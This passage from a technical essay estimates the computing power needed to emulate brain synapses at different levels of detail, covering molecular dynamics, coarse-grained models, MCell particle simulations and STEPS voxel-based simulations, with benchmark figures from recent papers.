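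Rizo, Jaczynska and Rosenmund (2025), in *Evaluation of synaptotagmin‐1 action models by all‐atom molecular dynamics simulations*, then tested popular ideas about how synaptotagmin triggers release, for example by bending the membranes or bridging them. They ran five simulations of 450 to 668 nanoseconds and again saw no fusion. In a matched pair of simulations, the membranes were touching after 90 nanoseconds without synaptotagmin but were still apart with it. They conclude that synaptotagmin gets in the way when it is near the contact point and must act from farther away. The simulations are reasonable evidence about how the proteins push and pull, but the absence of fusion in half a microsecond is weak evidence about what happens over 60 microseconds.

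### From one site to a whole brain

At 16 simulated nanoseconds a day, simulating one second of this release site would take about 170,000 years. A dendritic spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres contains about 1,400 times as many atoms as this site.

With steps of 2 femtoseconds, each Frontera node updated about 11 million atoms per second. A brain of 10^26 atoms running in real time needs:

10^26 atoms × 5×10^14 steps per second = 5×10^40 atom updates per second

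That would take about 4×10^33 nodes. At one kilogram each, they would weigh 2,000 times as much as the Sun. Simulating one release site at each of 10^15 synapses, and nothing else in the brain, would still take 3×10^29 nodes.

Newer hardware is much faster. In *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues ran GROMACS, the program that Rizo's group used, on four Nvidia GB200-generation GPUs and simulated 1.44 million atoms at 272 nanoseconds a day. Each GPU was about as fast as all 48 Frontera nodes, but the GPUs had an easier system to simulate, a mixture of water and ethanol with simplified long-range electrical forces. At this speed, simulating a brain in real time would take about 10^32 GPUs.

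The same tests show that 1,000 operations per atom is far too low. On four of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs, a system of 360,000 atoms ran at 671 nanoseconds a day, or about 350 million atom updates per second on each GPU. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (Johansson, Weinberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the H100's peak as 34 trillion high-precision operations per second, so the GPU could in theory do about 100,000 operations in the time it takes to update one atom. It does fewer because molecular dynamics programs spend much of their time fetching data. An equally inefficient computer would need a peak of about 5×10^45 FLOPS to simulate a whole brain, 500 times the roadmap's 10^43.

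### Why more machines don't shorten the wait

The figure of 10^32 GPUs measures the total work and assumes that the GPUs could share it perfectly. In practice, they can simulate different regions of space at the same time, but they have to simulate the time steps in order, because each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced.

Dividing space among more GPUs also stops speeding up the simulation at some point. Doijade and colleagues find that an H100 is not fully used when it has fewer than 10,000 to 25,000 atoms. At every step, GPUs have to send each other data on the atoms near their shared boundaries. Starting a task on a GPU typically takes 2 to 10 microseconds, and GROMACS starts about 20 per step, though it can overlap some of this with other work. At its fastest, GROMACS takes 100 to 200 microseconds per step, which is 5,000 to 10,000 steps per second.

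Johansson and colleagues found a lower maximum speed for LAMMPS, another widely used program, on some of the world's largest supercomputers. With enough nodes, it reached about 1,000 steps per second however many atoms it simulated, using either a very simple force field or a machine-learned one.

Simulating one second of brain activity takes 5×10^14 steps of 2 femtoseconds each. This would take 1,600 years at 10,000 steps per second, or 16,000 years at 1,000 steps per second. The table shows how long some set-ups would take to simulate a release event and a full second at their measured speeds.

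| Set-up | Steps per second | 60 microseconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release site, 5.9 million atoms, 48 Frontera nodes | 93 | 10 years | 170,000 years |
| GROMACS test, 23 million atoms, 1,152 H100s | 4,100 | 12 weeks | 3,800 years |
| GROMACS test, 45,000 atoms, 4 H100s | 9,500 | 5 weeks | 1,700 years |

An all-atom simulation of vesicle fusion over the whole 60 microseconds looks feasible on an existing machine, given the 12-week figure and a test system four times as large as the release site. That seems true even if calculating long-range electrical forces properly makes the simulation a few times slower.

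At 20,000 atoms per GPU, a brain's 10^26 atoms would occupy 5×10^21 GPUs. Even if all of them could keep up 10,000 steps per second, they would take 1,600 years to simulate one second and close to 6 million years to simulate an hour. Adding the rest of the 10^32 GPUs would not make this any faster.

Hardware designed for molecular dynamics, such as the Anton machines of D. E. Shaw Research, can compute steps faster than general-purpose computers. But even at a million steps per second, one second of brain activity would take 16 years to simulate. Running in real time would require a step every 2 femtoseconds, or about 170,000 steps per tick of a 3-gigahertz processor clock. Light travels only 0.6 micrometres in 2 femtoseconds, so one part of the computer would have no time to send its atoms' positions to another.

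### Reactions that standard force fields leave out

Even with all this computing power, an atom-by-atom simulation of the brain with a standard force field would leave out much of the chemistry that changes a synapse. The force field fixes the list of bonds in advance, so phosphorylation could not occur. A concentration model needs far less computing and can include phosphorylation as a reaction with a measured rate.

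Some force fields do allow chemical reactions. ReaxFF, an older one based on hand-built formulas, recalculates at each step which atoms are bonded and how charge moves between them. In Johansson and colleagues' tests, it could not exceed 100 steps per second on any machine, whatever the number of atoms.

A newer approach replaces most of the formula with a neural network trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues (2026), in *SO3LR Tauri*, trained three such models on 148 million small structures covering 85 elements. On one AMD MI355X GPU, the models take 0.69, 0.98 and 3.2 microseconds per atom per 1-femtosecond step, depending on their size. GROMACS on an H100 takes about 0.003 microseconds per atom per step and can use steps twice as long. Allowing reactions at close to quantum-mechanical accuracy therefore multiplies the computing time by several hundred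 to a few thousand.

With the middle-sized model on eight GPUs, the simulation of the release site would advance about one step per second. Simulating the 60 microseconds would take 1,700 years, and a full second would take 28 million years. Simulating a brain in real time would require about 10^35 GPUs, again ignoring the limit on steps per second.

The number of atoms is a smaller obstacle than the number of steps. One GPU can hold up to 84 million atoms. By treating a larger system one region at a time, Kabylda and colleagues used a single GPU to calculate the forces on 2 billion atoms once. This took 52 minutes and included only part of the long-range interactions. A dendritic spine has about 8 billion atoms, slightly more than the simplest living cell, so one GPU could calculate its forces once in about three and a half hours. Simulating one second of the spine's activity would require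 repeating that calculation 10^15 times. Kabylda and colleagues consider systems beyond 10 to 100 million atoms out of reach for ordinary simulation with these models.

Accuracy is also a problem. A reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier, the energy that the molecules need to react. For a sequence of reactions that forms and breaks several kinds of bond, the largest model's barriers differed from a quantum-mechanical reference by 2.9 kilocalories per mole on average. At body temperature, an error of that size changes the rate about a hundredfold. The largest model was more accurate for an enzyme reaction involving vitamin B12, giving a barrier of 16.3 kilocalories per mole instead of 18.0, but this error would still make the reaction about 16 times too fast. None of the three reactions examined in detail was a phosphorylation. In simulations with the middle-sized model,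 water molecules spread at only about half the measured speed.

These models seem more useful for studying single reactions. Simulating a kinase that attaches ten phosphates a second takes 10^14 steps of 1 femtosecond per phosphate, and almost all of them cover the wait before the reaction. A chemist can instead calculate the height of the reaction's energy barrier and derive the rate from it. A concentration model or a particle-based simulation can then use that rate.

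### What coarser models save and lose

Modellers can also save computing power by merging atoms into larger beads, a method called coarse-graining. *Using multiscale molecular dynamics simulations to explore the fusion machinery* (An, Sharma and Lindau, 2025) compares two versions. The widely used MARTINI force field merges about four atoms, plus any hydrogens attached to them, into one bead. Molecules also diffuse about four times as fast in MARTINI, so each simulated microsecond includes more molecular movement.

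A drawback of MARTINI is that the modeller generally has to specify the shape of each protein's backbone in advance. In a 2011 MARTINI simulation, SNAREs fused two small vesicles within microseconds if the linkers were stiff, but not if they were flexible, and the method could not show which is right. In the 2022 all-atom simulations, the linkers were free to take either form, and they stayed loose and stuck to the membranes. In the 2024 simulation, however, the membranes fused only after the modellers had zipped the linkers.

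Butu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Why are so many fusogens rod-shaped?*, simplify much further, representing each lipid as four beads and every four amino acids in a SNARE helix as one bead, and leaving out the water. Their time step is 0.068 nanoseconds, 34,000 times as long as 2 femtoseconds, so they can simulate many milliseconds.

In this model, SNAREs are rods that jostle one another and the membranes at random. Each rod has more room to move the further it is from the contact point, so the rods drift outwards and pull the membranes together, without needing to transmit any energy from zipping. Six simple rods fused two vesicles in 2.8 milliseconds on average. Round proteins clustered at the contact point and failed to fuse the vesicles in a total of about 30 milliseconds.

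Butu and colleagues argue that real fusion takes milliseconds, far beyond the reach of all-atom simulation, and that fusion in the 2024 simulation was probably so fast because its modellers forced the linkers to zip. This could be consistent with the 60-microsecond delay, which shows how soon release can begin, since a typical vesicle may take longer. But their timing is not independent evidence, because they chose the properties of the linkers with millisecond fusion in mind and set the length of the time step by matching how fast lipids spread. The comparison between rods and round proteins is more convincing because it depends less on those choices.

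An emulation may not need to resolve this disagreement. A release site sends neurotransmitter to the rest of the brain, so the emulation needs the probability that a vesicle fuses at each moment, given the recent calcium. Atomic details affect this probability, sometimes strongly. Rizo and colleagues estimate that distorting complexin's helix could take 1.8 times the typical thermal energy per SNARE complex. With four complexes acting together, this would slow zipping by a factor of e^7.2, or about 1,300. But such a difference changes how often vesicles fuse, which experimenters can measure directly, and the emulation can store the result as a few numbers per synapse.

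If an emulation had to simulate membranes, beads as coarse as those of Butu and colleagues would take the least computing power of these options. The brain has very roughly 10^23 lipid molecules, or 4×10^23 beads, and its proteins would add about as many beads again. With 1,000 operations per bead per step and 1.5×10^10 steps per second, the total is about 10^37 FLOPS. That is one ten-millionth of the 10^44 FLOPS needed to simulate every atom at 1,000 operations per atom per step, but still millions of times more than the 4×10^30 FLOPS needed to track each protein as a single particle.

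## One synapse simulated as individual diffusing molecules

Neuroscientists already run particle-based simulations of single synapses. Their run times suggest that the whole-brain estimate of 4×10^30 FLOPS, which assumes 1,000 operations per update, is about a hundred times too low for existing software. The simulations also suggest that much of the chemistry in a dendritic spine could be modeled without tracking molecules' positions, which would reduce the computation by far more than a factor of a hundred.

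### How MCell moves molecules

Most of the work described here uses a program called MCell, short for Monte Carlo Cell. *MCell4 with BioNetGen* (Husar, Ordyan and colleagues, 2024) describes its latest version. The modeller specifies the shapes of the membranes, the number of molecules of each kind, and how fast they diffuse and react. MCell then advances the simulation in steps, usually of 1 microsecond.

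In each step, every free molecule moves in a random direction by a random distance. The distances follow from the diffusion equation, and their root mean square is √(6DΔt), where D is the molecule's diffusion constant and Δt is the time step. For calcium, D is 220 square micrometres per second, so a calcium ion typically moves 36 nanometres in a microsecond. Calbindin, a protein that binds calcium, moves about 13 nanometres in the same time.

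MCell then traces the path from the old position to the new one. If another molecule lies within a set distance r of the path, the two have collided and may react. To find the right probability, suppose that a molecule moves among stationary partners at concentration c, and that its average step has length L. In each step it sweeps out a volume of πr²L, so it meets πr²Lc partners on average. According to the measured rate constant k, it should react kcΔt times. These agree if each collision leads to a reaction with probability

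p = kΔt / (πr²L)

The concentration cancels out, so the program doesn't need it. For calcium and a typical calcium-binding protein, with r = 5 nanometres and a time step of 0.1 microseconds, p is about 5%. L grows with the square root of the time step, so p does too. For this pair, p would reach 100% at a step of about 40 microseconds, and with longer steps the program would miss reactions.

A molecule can also change on its own, for example by releasing a calcium ion. MCell draws a random waiting time until the change, −ln(u)/k, where k is the rate of the change and u is a random number between 0 and 1.

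MCell represents membranes as meshes of triangles, which modellers can build from electron microscope images. A molecule that hits a triangle bounces off unless it meets a receptor or pump and reacts with it. Each membrane protein takes up a small tile of the surface, but molecules in the fluid take up no space, so MCell ignores crowding.

MCell also does not calculate voltages. The spine model in *Calmodulin Activation by Calcium Transients in the Postsynaptic Density of Dendritic Spines* gets them from a compartment model in another program, NEURON. Given the voltage, MCell can let calcium ions through an open channel one at a time, at random moments. A calcium current of 1 picoampere carries about 3 million ions per second.

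### What is in a synapse

The best-studied spine in these simulations is number 37 from a reconstructed piece of hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. It is of median size for that tissue, and its volume of 0.016 cubic micrometres is about a sixth that of the spine used in earlier estimates. The table lists its contents in two MCell models, from 2015 and 2025. Some numbers are published counts, and the others were calculated from the models' concentrations and densities.

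| Molecule | Number in spine 37 |
|---|---|
| Free calcium ions at rest | 1 |
| Voltage-dependent calcium channels | 1 |
| PP1, a phosphatase | 12 |
| NMDA receptors | 15 |
| AMPA receptors | about 40 |
| CaMKII, a kinase | 60, with 12 subunits each |
| Calmodulin | 290 |
| Calcium pumps and exchangers | at least 350 |
| Calbindin | about 430 |
| Other calcium-binding proteins, fixed in place | about 760 |

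The models include about 2,600 proteins, counting each CaMKII subunit separately. At Milo's figure of 3 million proteins per cubic micrometre, the spine should hold about 48,000, so the models include roughly one in twenty. They leave out, among other things, the actin filaments that give the spine its shape and the machinery that adds AMPA receptors to the membrane.

On the sending side, the 2025 model starts with seven vesicles docked at the membrane, each holding 1,500 molecules of glutamate. A pulse releases glutamate with an initial probability of about 0.2, and an empty docking site takes about five seconds to refill. *Modelling Vesicular Release at Hippocampal Synapses* describes a separate MCell model of a piece of axon with a volume of 1 cubic micrometre. At Milo's density, that volume would contain about 3 million proteins. In this model, as in experiments, calcium diffuses at an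 effective rate of 50 square micrometres per second instead of 220, because the ions repeatedly bind to proteins.

Biochemists have measured the copy numbers of many proteins on the sending side of the synapse and, more recently, how fast several of them move. How the molecules are organised there is still unclear, according to *A minimalist model to measure interactions between proteins and synaptic vesicles*, so modellers know more about how many of each protein to include than about where to put them.

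### Calcium in 88 reconstructed spines

Biochemists mostly measure reaction rates on isolated proteins, which may behave differently inside a cell. They usually check for this by mixing purified proteins and seeing whether the mixture reproduces what the cell does, but nobody can rebuild a spine in a test tube. In *Computational reconstitution of spine calcium transients from individual proteins*, Bartol, Keller and colleagues (2015) tried to rebuild one in an MCell simulation instead.

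The researchers started from 100 electron microscope slices, each 50 nanometres thick, covering a block of hippocampus of 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. They traced the membranes and enlarged the space between cells from 8% to 20% of the volume to correct for shrinkage during tissue preparation. They then added receptors, channels, pumps and calcium-binding proteins to two stretches of dendrite with 88 complete spines between them, and placed glutamate transporters on the neighbouring astrocyte, a supporting cell that clears glutamate away. The simulation used a time step of 1 microsecond, or 0.1 microseconds for calcium.

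They then tried to reproduce experiments in which a voltage pulse travels back from the cell body into the dendrites and a fluorescent dye shows the calcium level. They took most reaction rates from published measurements but adjusted nine numbers, mainly the densities of pumps and channels. For each combination of setting and dye condition, they averaged 100 runs, placing the proteins at random each time. One round of tuning, with 14 settings and three dye conditions, took 4,200 runs.

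The final model matched the experiments well, but this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Bartol and colleagues had tuned the model to these experiments. The match does show that rates measured in test tubes can account for what happens in a spine, given plausible densities. Extrapolating to no dye gave a calcium rise in the spines of 0.5 to 1.0 micromoles per litre, which decayed with a time constant of 20 to 40 milliseconds. The most doubtful density is that of one calcium pump, at 998 per square micrometre of spine membrane, about three times what earlier measurements suggested. The researchers think spines do have that many, but the pump might instead work faster in living cells, or something else might be removing calcium.

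Researchers can also remove the dye from the simulation and count the calcium ions directly. The peaks were much higher than the dye-based estimates because the dye reacts too slowly to follow the initial rise. When a voltage pulse followed glutamate by 10 milliseconds in spine 37, calcium rose to 4.0 micromoles per litre on average, or about 40 free ions in that small volume.

That average covers only the runs in which any calcium entered. With glutamate alone or the voltage pulse alone, no calcium entered in many runs. Even with both, usually no more than one NMDA receptor had bound the two glutamate molecules it needs to open. A model that always gave the spine the average amount of calcium would therefore get most individual events wrong. An emulation could instead draw the number of open channels at random, using probabilities from the detailed simulation.

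### From one spine to 10^15 synapses

The 2015 paper gives no computing times, but a later one does. Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII*, attached spine 37 to a plain cylinder in place of the dendrite and added calmodulin, PP1 and CaMKII. CaMKII is a kinase that helps to strengthen synapses, and some researchers have proposed it as a memory switch. Fifty runs of 11 simulated seconds each took 7 to 10 days on 50 nodes of a computer cluster. MCell can't divide one run among several processors, so each run probably had a node to itself and used only one of its cores. If so, simulating one second of one synapse took 15 to 22 hours on one core.

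Nearly all of this work went into the cylinder, which has 36 times the volume of the spine and holds most of the roughly 27,000 diffusing proteins. That work is still relevant to an estimate for the whole brain, which has to include the tissue around synapses. The spine and cylinder together have a volume of 0.6 cubic micrometres, and the brain has 1.2 cubic micrometres of tissue per synapse.

With steps of 1 microsecond, these run times mean a core made about 400,000 protein moves per second. A newer benchmark found a roughly similar speed. Keto and colleagues simulated 5,000 calcium ions and 4,000 calmodulin molecules in MCell4 on a Mac with an Apple M4 Pro chip, and one simulated second took about 10 minutes, whatever the shape of the cell. That is at most 1.5 million moves per second, and fewer once calcium ions bind to calmodulin. They used steps of 10 microseconds, in which a calcium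 ion typically jumps 115 nanometres, about the width of the thinnest branches they simulated. With the usual 1-microsecond steps, the simulation would take about ten times as long.

Husar and colleagues reported only relative speeds from their tests. MCell4 ran a model of CaMKII ten times as fast as the earlier version used for such models, but was slower than MCell3 on tissue reconstructions with millions of triangles.

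The table scales these results up to 10^15 synapses running in real time. It assumes a peak of 5×10^10 FLOPS per core, which is typical of recent processors. The last row assumes that each synapse has 4 million proteins, all moving, and that the simulation runs at the speed of the 2025 model.

| Simulation | Core time per synapse-second | Cores for a brain | Peak FLOPS for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
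| Calcium and calmodulin, 10-microsecond steps | 10 minutes | 6×10^17 | 3×10^28 |
| Spine 37 with CaMKII | 15 to 22 hours | 5×10^19 to 8×10^19 | 3×10^30 |
| Every protein | 4 months | 10^22 | 5×10^32 |

A core with this peak could do more than 100,000 operations in the time that MCell takes to move one protein. This explains the hundredfold gap between the last row and the estimate based on 1,000 operations. Programs written for graphics processors could probably narrow this gap, since MCell uses one core at a time and spends much of its time searching for collisions and looking up reactions.

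Unlike with molecular dynamics, adding more hardware would help. A second of brain activity takes only a million steps of 1 microsecond each. At GROMACS's top speed of about 10,000 steps per second, those steps would take 100 seconds, compared with 1,600 years for molecular dynamics.

The middle row covers much less than a working synapse. The 2025 model reads its voltages and glutamate releases from files prepared in advance, so activity in the spine can't affect them. Calcium stores inside the cell release nothing. CaMKII becomes active but can act only on itself, so the synapse never gets stronger or weaker. Modellers often study these changes in strength with methods that need less computing power. McCabe and colleagues mention a 2023 model of AMPA receptors that treats the spine as two well-mixed compartments, the membrane and the fluid inside.

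### A protein with 10^14 states

The computing power needed increases with the number of molecules and with the number of forms a single molecule can take. CaMKII is the standard example of a molecule with many forms.

Calmodulin has two halves, and each can hold zero, one or two calcium ions, which gives nine forms. A CaMKII subunit can carry any of these nine or no calmodulin at all. It can also have a phosphate group at a site called Thr286, or not. That makes 10 × 2 = 20 states. (Husar and colleagues give 18, and the difference hardly matters here.) The enzyme has 12 subunits in two stacked rings of six. Using their figure, and dividing by 12 because the same pattern can appear in 12 orientations, the number of distinct states is

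18^12 / 12 ≈ 10^14

Each added detail multiplies the number of states. One more independent on/off site on each subunit would give 2^12, or 4,096, times as many. CaMKII in the forebrain also mixes two main types of subunit, a detail the 2025 model leaves out.

A concentration model normally has one variable for each state. At four bytes per variable, CaMKII alone would take up about 400 terabytes for a single well-mixed spine. At most 60 of the 10^14 variables could differ from zero at once, because the spine contains only 60 of these enzymes. Storing each enzyme individually takes far less memory. Each subunit's 20 possible states fit into five bits, so 12 subunits need 60 bits, and all 60 enzymes fit into 480 bytes at eight bytes each.

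Nobody could list every reaction between 10^14 states, so the reactions also need a compact description. In **rule-based modelling**, the modeller describes only the part of a molecule that matters for a reaction. Under one rule for CaMKII, a subunit carrying calmodulin can gain a phosphate if its right-hand neighbour is active, whatever state the other ten subunits are in. The rate is 0.96 per second if both carry calmodulin with all four calcium ions, and 0.1 per second if either has fewer. The 2025 model covers this process with 72 rules.

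Some programs expand such rules into a full list of reactions before they start, which is impossible for CaMKII. A **network-free** program such as MCell4 instead applies the rules during the simulation. When two molecules collide, MCell4 checks which rules fit their current states, works out the product and stores the result in case the same pair of states comes up again. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many molecules there are and how often they react, and hardly at all on how many states are possible. MCell4 periodically deletes stored results for states that no longer exist in the simulation. Its predecessor could not do this, and gradually slowed down as its memory filled up.

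A modeller could also avoid the problem by treating the subunits as independent, which needs only 20 variables. But this ignores which subunits are next to each other, and a subunit can gain a phosphate only from an active neighbour. Tracking pairs of neighbours would need 400 variables and might be accurate enough, though the modeller would have to test it against the full model.

### Keeping the molecules but not their positions

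CaMKII is a good reason to track molecules individually, but a much weaker reason to track their positions. Some network-free programs leave out space. They give every molecule its own state and let any molecule meet any other. How much accuracy this would lose depends on how much the molecules' positions affect the outcome.

The location of CaMKII seems to matter little in spine 37. When Bartol and colleagues moved half of the CaMKII into a thin layer under the receptors, close to where calcium enters, the share of subunits that gained a phosphate barely changed. In a simpler, box-shaped spine, Husar and colleagues found small but significant differences when they confined CaMKII and calmodulin in a similar way.

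They also give an example in which space matters more, a model of a biological clock that oscillated faster when its molecules diffused slowly. The molecules stayed near the single copies of the genes that produced them, so they met each other more often than in a well-mixed volume. However, to save computing time, the reactions ran about a million times faster than in the original model, which made diffusion slower relative to them. The example shows that the effect is possible, but is little evidence of how large it is in a real cell.

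A difference of a few molecules can have a large effect. When Bartol and colleagues halved the PP1 in spine 37, from 12 molecules to about 6, 192 CaMKII subunits still had their phosphate at the start of a second round of stimulation, up from 90. If real spines are this sensitive, an emulation would need accurate counts of some rare proteins at each synapse, even if it could ignore where they are.

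Ignoring the molecules' positions would save a lot of computing. Spine 37 has about 800 diffusing proteins, so a particle-based program makes 800 million moves per simulated second. A program that doesn't track positions only has to process reactions. At rest, about one calcium ion is free, and at the model's rates it binds to the fixed proteins about 20,000 times a second. Including its other binding partners and counting each release as a reaction brings the total to somewhat under 100,000 reactions per second, although the rate rises for tens of milliseconds whenever calcium enters. At 1,000 operations per reaction, 10^15 such spines would need about 10^23 FLOPS. This is far below the 3×10^30 FLOPS needed when positions are tracked, but it is about ten times what the 2008 roadmap allows for a purely electrical model, and it covers only the calcium and CaMKII chemistry of resting spines.

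## A dendrite simulated with random reactions in small volumes

Ignoring the positions of molecules is safer in a dendritic spine than in the dendrite it grows from. A free calcium ion diffuses across a spine half a micrometre wide in about 0.2 milliseconds. It would need more than 20 seconds to travel 100 micrometres along a dendrite, and proteins would bind it or pump it out long before then. A voxel-based simulation divides the dendrite into small volumes, called voxels, and tracks which voxel each molecule is in. Neuroscientists have simulated the whole dendritic tree of a Purkinje cell, one of the largest neurons in the brain, this way.

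### Gillespie's algorithm

Most voxel-based programs build on an algorithm that the physicist Daniel Gillespie published in the 1970s. Suppose a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres contains 6 free calcium ions, 100 free copies of a calcium-binding protein, and 20 copies that already hold an ion. Two reactions can happen: a free ion binds to a free protein, or a protein releases its ion. Each has a propensity, which is its expected number of events per second:

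a_1 = c_1 × (free ions) × (free proteins)

a_2 = c_2 × (proteins holding an ion)

A plausible rate constant for binding is 100 per second per micromole per litre. In this volume, a concentration of one micromole per litre is 60 molecules, so c_1 = 100/60 = 1.66 per second. If a bound ion leaves at c_2 = 50 per second, both propensities are about 1,000 per second.

The program then draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, u_1 and u_2. The time until the next event is −ln(u_1)/(a_1 + a_2). The event is binding if u_2 is less than a_1/(a_1 + a_2), and release otherwise. With u_1 = 0.3 and u_2 = 0.7, the next event is a release after 0.6 milliseconds. The spine now has 7 free ions, 101 free proteins and 19 bound ones, so the propensities change to about 1,170 and 950, and the program draws two new random numbers.

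This procedure has no fixed time step, and as long as the volume is well mixed, it gives every possible sequence of events exactly the right probability. But the program has to simulate the events one at a time, and when many reactions are possible, it also has to search a long list for the chosen one. Chen and De Schutter (2017), in *Parallel STEPS*, describe how better data structures make the search time independent of the list's length rather than proportional to it.

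The simulation needs only one more kind of reaction to include space. A calcium ion jumping from voxel 1 to voxel 2 counts as a reaction that removes an ion from the first and adds one to the second. For cubic voxels of width h, a molecule with diffusion constant D jumps to each neighbouring voxel at a rate of D/h². Each voxel has six neighbours, so the molecule jumps a total of 6D/h² times a second. STEPS, a program from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, uses tetrahedra instead of cubes because they fit the curved surface of a neuron better, but it also treats diffusion as a reaction.

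### How the work grows as voxels shrink

A program that simulates each jump of N molecules between voxels must process 6ND/h² jumps per simulated second, where D is the diffusion coefficient and h is the voxel width. Halving the voxel width therefore quadruples that number but leaves the number of chemical reactions unchanged. Chen and De Schutter saw this pattern when they refined the mesh of a test box.

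An explicit grid solver, which stores a concentration in every voxel and updates all of them at each step, gets expensive much faster. A volume V contains V/h³ voxels. The time step can't exceed about h²/6D, or more of the substance would leave a voxel than the voxel contained. Multiplying the voxels by the steps per second gives:

(V/h³) × (6D/h²) = 6VD/h⁵ updates per second

Shrinking the voxels from 0.1 to 0.02 micrometres therefore multiplies the work by 25 for a program that follows jumps and by 3,125 for a grid solver.

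Free calcium shows what this means for a brain. At 100 nanomoles per litre, a cubic micrometre contains about 60 free ions. In voxels 0.1 micrometres wide, with D = 220 square micrometres per second, each ion jumps about 1.3×10^5 times a second. The total is:

60 × 1.2×10^15 × 1.3×10^5 ≈ 10^22 jumps per second

This treats all the tissue as the inside of cells. The fluid outside cells has roughly 10,000 times as much free calcium, which a modeller would represent as a concentration.

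Only one voxel in 17 contains a free ion, so a grid solver would make 17 times as many updates as there are jumps. But updating a concentration for diffusion takes perhaps 10 operations, while simulating a jump could take 1,000, because it requires drawing random numbers, finding the event and revising the propensities. The grid solver would then need less computing power even for a substance this scarce.

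Free calcium also accounts for only a small part of the computation. Spine 37, the reconstructed spine from the MCell simulations, has about 27,000 molecules of the calcium-binding protein calbindin per cubic micrometre. Each jumps about an eighth as often as a calcium ion, but there are 450 times as many calbindin molecules as free calcium ions. The table extends these estimates to a whole brain, assuming that proteins in general diffuse at 10 square micrometres per second.

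| Tracked in 0.1-micrometre voxels | Updates per second | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Free calcium, as a concentration | 2×10^23 | 2×10^24 |
| Free calcium, jump by jump | 10^22 | 10^25 |
| Calbindin, jump by jump | 5×10^23 | 5×10^26 |
| Every protein, jump by jump | 2×10^25 | 2×10^28 |

The estimate in the last row is less than a hundredth of the 4×10^30 FLOPS needed to track every protein as a particle. A protein jumps between these voxels about 6,000 times a second, while a particle-based program moves it a million times a second. The estimate is probably still too high, because it assumes that every protein diffuses, when many are fixed in place.

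But voxels must be small enough for molecules to mix within them before reacting. A calcium ion surrounded by this much calbindin, and binding at the rate in the example, stays free for about 0.2 milliseconds. In that time it diffuses half a micrometre, so voxels 0.1 micrometres wide are small enough.

Very small voxels cause the opposite problem. Two molecules can react only when they are in the same voxel, and as voxels shrink, they rarely are. *Close agreement between deterministic vs. stochastic modeling of first-passage time* (Matveev, 2022) describes this as losing all reactions. The smallest usable width is roughly k/4D, where k is the reaction's rate constant. For calcium in the example, this is only 0.2 nanometres, so the limit matters mainly for molecules that move slowly but react quickly.

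### Purkinje dendrites on supercomputers

STEPS originally ran on a single core. Chen, Hepburn and colleagues (2017) recall in *STEPS 3* that simulating calcium and voltage in about a quarter of a Purkinje cell's dendritic tree took months, even on a state-of-the-art desktop computer. Chen, Carel and colleagues (2022) report in *STEPS 4.0* that a single run covering 500 milliseconds often took weeks.

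Gillespie's algorithm is hard to divide among cores because any event can change what happens next. If a molecule jumps into another core's part of the dendrite, that core may have already simulated past the arrival time and have to undo that work. One early attempt got only an eightfold speed-up from 12 cores.

Chen and De Schutter avoided this by not timing each jump exactly. Their program divides time into short windows. In each window, every core runs Gillespie's algorithm on the reactions in its own voxels. The core then calculates how many molecules should have left each voxel, moves them all at once, and sends the totals to neighbouring cores. Each window is about as long as the shortest time that any type of molecule typically stays in a voxel. For calcium in 0.1-micrometre cubes, that would be 8 microseconds. Moving molecules in batches introduces small errors.

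They tested the program on the chemistry of the earlier Purkinje model, with 15 kinds of molecule and 22 reactions. They couldn't yet compute voltage efficiently in parallel, so they used the calcium inflow recorded for each branch in an earlier simulation. On a branch divided into 111,664 tetrahedra, 1,000 cores simulated 30 milliseconds about 500 times as fast as the single-core version. In runs without the calcium inflow, the program spent most of its time simulating the movement of calcium-binding proteins.

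A full dendritic tree of 1,044,155 tetrahedra, also without inflow, ran more than 3,600 times as fast on 2,000 cores. This is a larger speedup than 2,000 cores would normally give, probably because each core's share of the data was small enough to fit in its fast local memory. But the simulation was only a speed test. Its mesh came from a reconstruction whose branches had been thickened or thinned for 3D printing, which made it useless for studying biology.

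STEPS 4.0 could run the complete model, including voltage and five types of ion channel, on a more realistic tree of 853,193 tetrahedra. Chen, Carel and colleagues used between 32 and 16,384 cores of the Blue Brain 5 supercomputer in Switzerland. The chemistry kept speeding up as they added cores, but the voltage calculation never ran more than ten times as fast as on 32 cores. Its share of the running time rose from 10% to 76%, although the electrical part of a brain model normally needs little computation. This limit comes more from the solver than from calculating voltage in general, since compartment models need far fewer elements to calculate the voltage along a branch.

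The new version's main improvement was its lower memory use. The older version kept a copy of the whole mesh on every core and needed at least 5 gigabytes per core, while the new one needed about 500 megabytes. It could also load a mesh of 101.6 million tetrahedra, though the researchers stopped that run once memory use had settled. However, adding cores didn't bring the requirement below 500 megabytes per core, and a mesh nearly four times as fine raised this minimum to 770 megabytes. Each core therefore seems to hold some data that grows with the size of the whole model, which would take too much memory in a simulation of an entire brain.

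The tree still had no spines. Chen, Carel and colleagues expect a mesh with all the visible spines to have 10 to 100 times as many tetrahedra. In *Vesicle and reaction-diffusion hybrid modeling with STEPS*, Hepburn, Lallouette and colleagues (2024) report that the parallel program has simulated an entire Purkinje cell for seconds of biological time.

These run times allow a rough check on the estimates for a brain. Suppose the single-core program took three weeks to simulate half a second of a quarter of a tree, and a whole tree has a volume of 10,000 cubic micrometres (10 millimetres of branches a little over a micrometre thick). Simulating one second of one tree would then take 24 weeks. Simulating 1.2×10^15 cubic micrometres of such tissue in real time would require about 2×10^18 cores, or 10^29 FLOPS at the peak speed per core used in the MCell estimates.

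This is about 200 times the estimate for calbindin alone. The Purkinje model contains more than calbindin, but much of the gap probably comes from inefficient use of the processors. When Chen, Carel and colleagues profiled STEPS 4.0, they found that the chemistry calculations were limited by the speed of fetching data from memory, so a processor that did arithmetic faster would barely help.

### Whether random chemistry changes the spikes

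The Purkinje model comes from *Stochastic calcium mechanisms cause dendritic calcium spike variability* (Anwar, Hepburn and colleagues, 2013), which investigated why Purkinje dendrites respond so unpredictably. When a Purkinje cell gets a strong input, its dendrites can produce a burst of calcium spikes, which are voltage peaks driven by calcium rushing in. Even in a single cell, these bursts vary in shape and in the number of spikes.

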